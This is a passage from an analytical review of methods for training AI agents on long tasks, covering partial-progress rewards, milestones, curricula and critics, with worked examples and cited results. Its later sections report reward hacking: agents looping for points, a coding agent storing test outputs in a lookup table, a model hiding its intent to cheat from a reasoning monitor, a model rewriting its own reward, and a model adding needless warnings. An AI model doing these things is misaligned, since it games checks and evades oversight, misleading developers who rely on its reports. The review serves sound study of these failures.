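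Some research has no agreed score. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article by members of the team in AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished hours early with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they mostly added caveats.

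Short tasks give little practice in managing a week's budget, abandoning a failing plan or returning to a better one, so we would expect these failures if transfer were incomplete. A poor harness could also cause some of them. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The research team also acknowledges that it includes well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement in AI. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, three of its members, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

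These experiments and the results from mathematics support a narrower version of premise 3. Greater capability has moved the limit very far where agents can check their work easily, but less far where each test is slow or a person has to judge the result.

It has become difficult to measure how far the limit has moved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports METR's June results for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust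 measurement.

If making a task ten times longer cuts the chance of success from even odds to one in 1,000, the lowest estimate implies that success would become that rare at about 113 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. The highest implies 2,700 hours, well over a working year. Real success rates probably fall more slowly, as OpenAI's do, and newer models have longer horizons. But companies already run projects of both lengths, so they could reach the limit without inventing longer tasks.

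The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects agents to overcome these limits soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's research. If they are right, agents will soon master projects like the ones they failed at in 2026, and the convergence claim may hold for those projects. A company could then give these agents research programmes that last for years, but it could not first collect thousands of finished programmes to train them on.

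## What rewards for partial progress and curricula add

According to premise 4, working around the limits of long tasks requires auxiliary rewards and curricula. Evidence that they help only partly supports that premise, because something else might help just as much.

### Rewarding points on the way to a solution

Fu and colleagues reward partial progress with a method they call progressive point matching, which needs one worked solution to each training problem. A language model breaks this reference solution into reasoning points, which are intermediate results that later steps can use without repeating the work behind them. The agent then attempts the problem without seeing the solution. The algorithm divides the attempt into segments, usually four of equal length, and another language model judges how many of the points the agent has reached by the end of each segment. If $\phi_k$ is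 the number reached by the end of segment $k$, the reward for that segment is

$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$$

Suppose the problem is to find the price of grass seed for a field 40 metres wide and 20 metres longer than it is wide. A kilogram of seed covers 50 square metres and costs £2, and the shop takes 10% off. The reference solution has five points: the length (60 metres), the area (2,400 square metres), the weight of seed (48 kilograms), the full price (£96) and the discounted price (£86.40). One agent follows this route but gets the discount wrong. Another finds that seed for a strip one metre wide costs £2.16 after the discount, then multiplies that by 40.

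| Attempt | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference route, wrong discount | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Strip route, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The second agent never calculated the area, the total weight or the full price, but it still gets credit for them. Reaching a point also earns every point that led up to it, so reaching the answer earns all five. Without that rule, the second attempt would score only 2, and training would favour the failed attempt over the successful one. The rule keeps the best policies the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy can always reach the answer.

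Fu and colleagues tried this on the 382 mathematics problems where training with an outcome reward had failed completely. About 95% of attempts could now contribute to an update, up from 0.2%. The model's success rate, measured with about 16,000 tokens per answer, rose from 0.4% to 3.5%. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries rose from 2.3% to 14.8%, but it still failed at most of the problems.

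An alternative called POPE keeps the reward unchanged and starts some training attempts from part of the reference solution. It reached 1.2% on the same problems, about a third of what the point rewards achieved. The outcome reward by itself left the rate at 0.4%.

The results on artificial word problems of three lengths show more clearly which part of the method matters.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
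|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process reward for logically correct steps | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, as one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, segment by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The process reward gave feedback on every segment but did slightly worse than the outcome reward on the long problems and much worse on the short ones, so frequent feedback was not enough by itself. A step can be logically correct without bringing the agent closer to the answer. On the longest problems, the agent also needed separate credit for each segment, since a single total for the attempt did no better than the outcome reward. On the shortest problems, separate credit did slightly worse than the outcome reward, as expected when the learner is hardly limited.

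The gains also depended on how the rewards were combined and scaled. In the word-problem experiments, Fu and colleagues added the point reward to the outcome reward. When they dropped the outcome reward, success on the longest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model, even though the points include the final answer. They found that the outcome reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. Dividing the rewards by their spread within each group, as GRPO usually does, was nearly as harmful.

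Point matching made little difference when the model could already solve some of the problems. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a broader set of competition problems. It solved 45.9% of held-out problems when trained with point matching and 44.1% with the outcome reward. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 53.5% with point matching and 56.0% with the outcome reward.

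The method's main drawback is that it needs a reference solution. Breaking one into points is easy, and even a 4-billion-parameter model found 97% of the true points in the longest word problems. But the problem has to be solved first. In the mathematics experiments, the solutions came from Gemini models far stronger than the ones being trained. A developer whose model is already the strongest available would need people to write the solutions, and a project nobody has completed has no reference solution.

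### Milestones in household and web tasks

Some tasks have recognisable stages, so a developer can reward an agent for reaching them even if it doesn't finish the task. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BEACON that does this. One of its test environments is ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which an agent might have to heat a potato and put it on a table. Simple rules detect milestones, such as picking up the potato or heating it, from changes in the simulation.

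BEACON splits each attempt into segments that end at milestones. Every action in a segment that reaches its milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step the action comes before the milestone. If the agent picks up the potato at step 4, its first four actions earn 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1 times the milestone reward. If it heats the potato at step 10, steps 5 to 10 earn rewards in the same way. If it then wanders without finding the table, the steps after step 10 earn nothing.

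The algorithm compares the rewards in each segment only with those from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so failing to find the table doesn't count against the way the agent picked up the potato. It then adds the usual GRPO comparison of final results.

With GRPO alone, between 39% and 47% of training attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, earning the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. BEACON raised the share of attempts that provided a useful signal from 23.7% to 82.0%. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and includes GiGPO, a method without milestone rewards that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

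| Method | ALFWorld, long tasks | WebShop (online shopping) | ScienceWorld (virtual experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.5% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO | 79.5% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 92.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

Milestones account for only part of the rise from 53.5% to 92.9% on long ALFWorld tasks, because GiGPO achieves two thirds of it by assigning credit more carefully. In ScienceWorld, GiGPO achieves only about a fifth of the improvement. As agents get further into a long task, they less often reach a state that another attempt has visited, so GiGPO has fewer comparisons to make. "Long" is relative here and means tasks that take more than seven steps by the best route.

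*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes MiRA, a method that uses milestones to train agents that operate websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task and checks which ones the agent has completed. MiRA then uses successful attempts to train a network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent completes the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4, the training labels are 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4, and then rise steadily to 1 at the end. During reinforcement learning, each action earns an extra reward in proportion to how much it raises the estimated progress.

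MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, from 6.4% to 43.0% on 165 web tasks. Most of this gain came from training on demonstrations, which brought the model to 30.9% before any reinforcement learning. From the same starting point, an earlier method called WebRL reached 35.1% with a final reward and its own curriculum. MiRA's advantage over WebRL is about 8 percentage points, or 13 tasks, which is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

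Subgoals also helped without training or any change to the reward. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals and had it review its progress at each step, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. Some of the value of milestones may therefore come from better planning, which a developer can get from the software around the model.

The subgoals were an imperfect measure of success. In a validation set, 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and 40% of the successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal. An agent could therefore exploit the subgoal rewards by completing every subgoal without doing what the user wanted.

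### Lengthening the task in stages

A curriculum can keep the outcome reward and change only the tasks. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on their chained school mathematics problems. They trained it for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of computation.

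| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All five lengths, mixed evenly | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum improved results on the longest chains, from 3.57% to 9.82%. Practice on single problems could not replace it, because the model's main weakness was in linking problems together. The model initially solved 35% of chains of two, about half of what its skill on single problems predicted. After the curriculum it solved 58.5%, about four fifths of the predicted rate.

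Training on shorter chains also improved the model's performance on longer ones. After practising on chains of up to four, the model already solved 9.23% of chains of five, so the final stage added little at that length. The earlier stages also made it more practical to train on chains of five. If every chain of five were equally hard, those stages would have raised the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success from 44% to 79%. The final model also solved 2.2% of chains of eight, which it had never practised, while the original model solved none.

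The benefits extended to some other tasks. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but in geometry it fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%.

Long training tasks usually cost more to produce than short ones. Motwani and colleagues therefore tried a four-stage curriculum with more short examples and only half as many chains of four. Accuracy on chains of four was almost the same, at 16.1% instead of 16.6%, but training used about 24% more tokens. More computation can therefore make up, to some extent, for having fewer long tasks.

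This experiment supports curricula but weakens the case for auxiliary rewards, because the model improved on long chains when rewarded only for the final answer. The approach requires short tasks that can be combined into long ones, and a program must be able to check the answers at every length. School arithmetic meets both requirements, but it is harder to see what the two-day version of a year-long engineering project would be.

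### Why both aids need fewer attempts

Motwani and colleagues also explain mathematically why a curriculum should help. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the agent gets step $k$ right given that it got every earlier step right, and let $s_k = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k$ be the probability that it gets the first $k$ steps right. As before, training only on the full task of $H$ steps takes a batch of roughly $1/s_H$ attempts, a number that grows exponentially with $H$.

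A curriculum trains on tasks of $k$ steps until $q_k$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, then adds another step. The designer chooses a target success rate $c$ for the full task and sets $\varepsilon$ so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H = c, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H}$$

Every earlier step has already met this standard, so the agent reaches step $k$ with a probability of at least $c$, however long the task is. The squared signal-to-noise ratio for a batch of $N$ attempts falls to roughly $N\varepsilon$ just before the agent moves on, because failures are rare by then. Keeping the squared ratio at 1 takes about

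$$N \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{H}{-\ln c}$$

attempts, so the batch grows only linearly with the horizon. For a 100-step task and a target of 50%, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.7% and the batch is about 144 attempts. Training on the whole chain from the start, at 90% reliability per step, takes about 37,600.

Rewards for partial progress can achieve the same result without a schedule. Suppose the agent always attempts the full task and earns 1 at each step for as long as it has made no mistake. The credit for step $k$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

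$$G_k = \sum_{t=k}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t \text{ are all correct}\right]$$

With rewards for partial progress, the agent immediately earns at least 1 for getting step $k$ right, even if it never finishes the task. The squared signal-to-noise ratio for that step therefore depends on $s_{k-1}$, the probability of reaching it, instead of $s_H$, the probability of finishing the task. At 90% reliability per step, the agent reaches the tenth step in 39% of attempts, even though it almost never finishes all 100. Training improves the early steps first, which makes later ones easier to reach, much as a curriculum would. Motwani and colleagues show that the batch size needed at each point is again proportional to $H$.

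In this model, either aid can replace the other. A developer with short tasks and checkable answers can use a curriculum, and one with a reliable way to check steps can use rewards for partial progress. Both require the agent to have a reasonable chance of completing each new step when it reaches it. If it has almost no chance, it gets stuck there.

The theory does not explain the result of mixing all the lengths. It predicts that an even mix of $H$ lengths would take about $H$ times as long as a curriculum, because only $1/H$ of the batches have the right length at any moment. With five lengths, progress should have been about five times slower. Instead, the trained model got worse, and its accuracy on chains of two fell from 35% to 13%. Something the theory leaves out must have gone wrong in that run, perhaps unstable training, so the experiment may exaggerate how much task order matters.

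### Critics

The main alternative to changing the reward is a critic, a learned estimate of the future objective reward an agent can expect from a given point in a task. Suppose a critic gives a research agent a 30% chance of success at the start and a 70% chance once it has found a key document. The agent then misreads the document and fails. Finding the document gets a credit of +0.4, and misreading it gets −0.7. These add up to −0.3, the final reward of 0 minus the initial expectation of 0.3. The critic divides the credit for the final result among the steps that led to it, without replacing the objective.

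Ordinary critics have had mixed results on long tasks, because their estimates are often inaccurate. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a critic, alongside BEACON. On long ALFWorld tasks, PPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (47.4% against 53.5%) but better with a 7-billion-parameter one (68.8% against 64.7%).

Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, improve the critic by testing its estimates. When a long attempt fills the model's working memory, the agent writes a summary and continues from there. Each summary is a point from which it can try again. FOCUS picks the points where another try should reduce the critic's error most, runs the agent onwards from them and combines the results with the critic's estimate:

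$$\tilde{V} = \frac{\kappa V + n\bar{G}}{\kappa + n}$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate, $\bar{G}$ is the average result of $n$ further tries, and $\kappa$ is the weight given to the critic's estimate, set to 1 in the experiments. If the critic predicts a 20% chance of success and two out of three further tries succeed, the combined estimate is 55%. FOCUS uses these combined estimates to assign credit and trains the critic on the new results.

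With a 9-billion-parameter model and equal budgets, FOCUS scored 55.4% on a test of difficult web research, and GRPO scored 48.2%. On a test of legal reasoning, FOCUS scored 56.5% and GRPO 52.4%. Placing the extra tries at random gave 52.7% on the legal test, hardly better than GRPO, so the extra tries helped only when FOCUS placed them well. With a 27-billion-parameter model, FOCUS's lead over GRPO on the legal test shrank to 2.0 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to 5.3. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the larger model already scored 73.4% before training.

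FOCUS shows that a developer can improve credit assignment on long tasks while keeping the objective reward, which counts against premise 4 as it stands. But a critic has to learn from results. If an agent has never succeeded at anything like the task, an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere, and every step gets zero credit. Reference solutions and milestones add information about how to succeed that the agent's own attempts don't contain. Critics and milestones can also work together. MiRA outperformed WebRL, and both methods used critics for the final result, so whatever MiRA's progress rewards added came on top of a critic.

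Improving a critic the way FOCUS does also requires that the agent be able to retry from the middle of a task, which is easy with a fixed collection of documents but much harder with a laboratory experiment or a negotiation.

### What a reward can do that a value estimate cannot

*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) makes the comparison exact for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Designers of such agents usually add a score for the state in which each plan ends, to account for what happens after that point. Chess programs have used these scores, called leaf-evaluation heuristics, for decades. A perfect critic would supply the ideal score for each final state, at least for a planner whose only flaw is that it stops too early.

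For any such score $L(s)$, a designer can build a reward function that produces the same behaviour. The reward adds the change in $L$ at every step to the objective reward $R_O$, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor. Over a plan of $d$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \gamma^t \left[ R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t) \right] = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^d L(s_d) - L(s_0)$$

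The right-hand side is the plan's score with the leaf-evaluation heuristic, minus $L(s_0)$. All plans start from $s_0$, so subtracting this constant doesn't change their ranking.

Some reward functions can express preferences that a leaf-evaluation heuristic cannot. Suppose the foraging bird from the earlier experiments can reach a square by two equally long routes without food, one of which passes through the dark room where its predictions fail. A leaf-evaluation heuristic must score the two plans equally because they start and end in the same places. A reward function can penalise entering the dark room, so that the bird prefers the other route.

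This extra freedom helps only when the planner makes mistakes along the way. If the planner examines every possible future correctly and its only fault is stopping too soon, perfect leaf values correct that fault completely, and no reward can do better. But planners for large problems usually sample a few possible futures, some of which include poor choices, and this introduces errors at every step of a plan. Sorg and colleagues found that a well-chosen reward could then outperform even the best possible leaf values.

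Their proof covers planning agents, so it doesn't show that language models with a good critic need a different reward. It does weaken the argument that a good critic makes the pure objective sufficient. An accurate estimate of future reward makes up for a lack of foresight, but a limited agent can have other faults that only a change of reward corrects.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The BEACON results allow a small test of how the value of these aids changes with ability and task length. The table shows BEACON's percentage-point advantage over GRPO in ALFWorld.

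| Model size | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.1 | 13.1 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 11.0 | 15.2 | 25.3 |

On the long tasks, the advantage shrinks as the model grows, as the convergence claim predicts for a fixed task. For both models, the advantage is largest on the long tasks, as the opposing argument predicts. Neither pattern is fully consistent, and two model sizes are too few to show whether longer tasks would offset greater ability.

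All these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Fu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, Motwani and colleagues up to 7 billion, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues 12 billion. The largest model in the FOCUS experiments had 27 billion. The tasks were also far shorter than the projects companies now give their agents. Leading developers disclose little about how they train agents for such projects. The temporary rewards Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 are one of the few published examples.

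The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 4. It suggests that auxiliary rewards and curricula are useful on long tasks, but doesn't show that they are necessary. They helped most when the agent almost never earned the outcome reward. When the agent already succeeded fairly often, careful credit assignment achieved much of the same gain with the objective reward alone.

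## How agents exploit auxiliary rewards and curricula

An auxiliary reward gives credit for something that usually accompanies success, such as completing a subgoal. An agent can earn this reward without succeeding. In the MiRA experiments, for example, some attempts completed every subgoal and still failed the task. Training makes such cases more common, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not the agent succeeds. Premise 5 is that agents can keep exploiting auxiliary rewards and curricula in this way.

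### When collecting pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent has 40 steps in which to write a market report. It earns 10 points if the client accepts the report, plus 1 point for each relevant source it finds, because good reports usually draw on several. An honest attempt takes all 40 steps, finds three sources and succeeds 30% of the time, so it earns 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 points on average. If the agent instead spends all 40 steps looking for sources and finds one every four steps, it earns 10 points. Training then favours collecting sources without writing the report.

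If $p$ is the chance that the client accepts the report and $B$ is the reward for it, finishing pays more than collecting only when

$$3 + pB > 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B > \frac{7}{p}$$

Developers add auxiliary rewards because success is rare, but rare success also makes this kind of exploit hard to outweigh with a final reward. A final reward of 24 is enough at a 30% success rate, but it has to exceed 7,000 if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Even that may not help in practice, because about 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and the updates from those groups would depend only on the number of sources.

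Greater ability can make an agent either more or less likely to hoard sources instead of finishing the task. With a final reward of 10, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time earns 11 points on average by finishing, which is more than it would get by hoarding. But if it has also learned to find a source every two steps, it can collect 20 points by hoarding, while finishing would earn only 13 even if it always succeeded.

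In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a distant goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward each time it headed towards the goal.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

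Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the boat race on a small text grid with Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training reward gives points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures progress around the course. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. After training, they stepped on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest models earned about 22 points of training reward and almost nothing on the hidden score, although the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before training had settled.

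Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models found the loop before they had ever completed a lap. Their figures suggest that the training reward was a second cause, because even a model that had tried both looping and racing properly would have earned only slightly more for racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the task. It scored 48 on the hidden measure but only 24 on the training reward, barely more than the looping models.

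### When two rewards can never conflict

A designer might hope to find an auxiliary reward that helps the agent and leaves nothing to exploit. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the objective reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the agent reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

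$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi)$$

and unhackable if it contains no such pair. In other words, the rewards are unhackable if earning more of the agent reward never means earning less of the objective.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set. A set meets this second condition if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. The set of all randomised policies that depend only on the current state is one example. On any such set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same return. An auxiliary reward that changes the ranking therefore makes the training reward hackable, unless the training reward then gives every policy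 the same return, which makes it useless for training.

This happens because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so small changes in behaviour can trade one kind of reward for another. In the market-report example, suppose a small change in policy yields half a source more on average and lowers the chance of acceptance by 2 percentage points. The training reward rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points, but the client is worse off. Reducing the reward for sources stops this trade from raising the training reward, but a trade with a smaller drop in the chance of acceptance would still raise it.

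The theorem's condition on the policies matters, because Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist if the set is finite and at least two of its policies behave differently. For example, an agent that could only write the report or do nothing could not exploit the reward for sources. The theorem doesn't strictly cover language models either, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so cannot adjust their behaviour after every text independently. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that a harmful trade exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads the agent to that trade and how much it harms the designer's goal.

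### One correct step and then silence

With a process reward, an agent can exploit the scorer's mistakes or the rule that combines the step scores. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with two scorers. One scorer had learned from solutions labelled with their first wrong step, and the other used a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was instead of labels. In both cases, the reward for a solution was roughly the lowest score among its steps.

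That rule is meant to keep good steps from masking a bad one, but it also favours short answers. Suppose a safe opening step scores 0.98, while a full solution usually contains a doubtful step that scores 0.80. A model then scores higher by writing one step and stopping. Qwen2.5-7B learned to do this after about 100 rounds of training with the label-free scorer. On a problem that gave two points on a parabola and asked for a constant in its equation, the model wrote only one sentence, proposing to start from the two points, and scored 0.98. With the scorer trained on labels, models ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which scored about 0.65.

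Gadetsky and colleagues also tried adding a verified outcome reward on 10% of the problems, but this might not be enough. In the example, if the model can solve 70% of the problems, a full solution now earns 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.87 on average, still less than the 0.98 for stopping early. In the experiments, the outcome reward did not reliably prevent or delay the hacking. Every model trained with the label-based scorer still collapsed, and in one run the collapse came earlier than without the outcome reward. A larger share of verified problems might have worked, but the researchers didn't test one.

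Two models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which had extra training in mathematics, completed the whole run with the label-free scorer without any sign of hacking. The larger one reached 82.9% on a standard test, compared with 80.1% when trained on the outcome reward alone. So models don't always exploit process rewards to the point of failure, but the same scorer can work for one model and fail for another.

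Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, multiplied step scores together and used the product as the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 71% when trained on the outcome reward alone. On hard problems, the process score rose during training while the number of correct answers stayed flat. The answers had come to suit the scorer used in training, which gave them 0.51 on average, while a second scorer not used in training gave them 0.03.

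Agrawal and colleagues also found that the scorer was fairly accurate on easier problems but much less accurate on harder ones, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. This is a problem for premise 4, because developers most need process rewards on problems so hard that the outcome reward provides no feedback, and process rewards are least accurate on those problems.

Similar failures have occurred in the training of frontier models. Xataka's Spanish article *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when Anthropic was training Mythos Preview. Anthropic had included a reward to encourage honesty, but the model learned that warnings and qualifications raised its score and added them excessively. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

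Penalties can go wrong in the same way. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but the model could also avoid it by not mentioning its plans. This kind of exploit is worse than an ordinary one because it also removes evidence the designer could have used to detect the problem.

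### Partial credit in large programs

Developers of coding agents often rely on automated tests that each check one part of a program, so the share of tests passed works like a reward for partial progress. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far that share can mislead. It used 30 programming projects, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

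Each project has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and combines the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a hidden test would check both in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

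They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, especially for large programs. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some small projects also had large gaps.

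The most blatant exploit came from a project to write a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the matching one for each test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used only the visible score, so it kept the table.

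Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed together, like a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, which stretches the term. An agent that tries to make the features work together and fails produces the same gap between visible and hidden test scores as one that never tries, so the gap may grow with program size partly because larger programs are harder to build. The study also didn't train any models. The visible tests guided each agent within a project, and the results don't show what a model would learn from training on thousands of projects with the same kind of partial credit.

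### Curricula with weak checks

An agent can exploit the rule for advancing through a curriculum even if every stage rewards only the final result. In the curriculum model of Motwani and colleagues, the agent advances once its error rate on the newest step falls to $\varepsilon$, which is about 0.7% for a 100-step task with a target success rate of 50%.

Now suppose the checker accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong steps. The agent appears to fail only when it makes a mistake and the checker notices, so its true error rate when it moves on is

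$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-f}$$

If the checker misses half of all mistakes, the agent leaves each stage with an error rate of 1.4%, and its true success rate on the full task is 25%. If the checker misses nine in ten, the error rate is 6.9% and the success rate is about 1 in 1,300. An accurate check at the end would detect the missed mistakes, but the agent would again succeed too rarely to learn from it. Reinforcement learning also tends to raise $f$, the fraction of mistakes that the checker misses, because it makes those mistakes more common.

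Developers who need many tasks can easily fall behind on checking them. In spring 2026, according to Xataka, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could review them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

A developer can also train a model to write the tasks, but this creates another reward to exploit. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) trains one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. The writer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree on the most common answer, since that suggests the problem is at the edge of the solver's ability. A badly worded problem can also produce this split. The method has no answer key, so the solver trains on its own most common answers, whose accuracy fell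 from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. This drop is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because harder problems would lower accuracy even if they were all sound.

Bad habits from early stages may also carry over to later ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had not encountered in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, while a model without the earlier training never did. The habit did spread, but only weakly. A more recent experiment, Countdown-Code, suggests that a little early cheating can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues report that when just 1% of the examples in a first round of fine-tuning showed cheating,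 that was enough to set off severe hacking during reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments trained agents on steadily longer tasks and measured exploitation at each length, so the evidence that curricula can be exploited is less direct than the evidence that process rewards can be.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

In an influential early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward and did worse by the true one. If exploitation had instead faded as agents improved, the convergence claim would still hold despite much of the evidence above. They tested agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood-sugar management, and varied the agents' size, training time and other abilities. In one traffic task, the reward was the cars' average speed, while the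 designers wanted short journeys. Smaller networks helped cars merge onto the motorway, but larger ones kept cars waiting on the slip road so that motorway traffic stayed fast.

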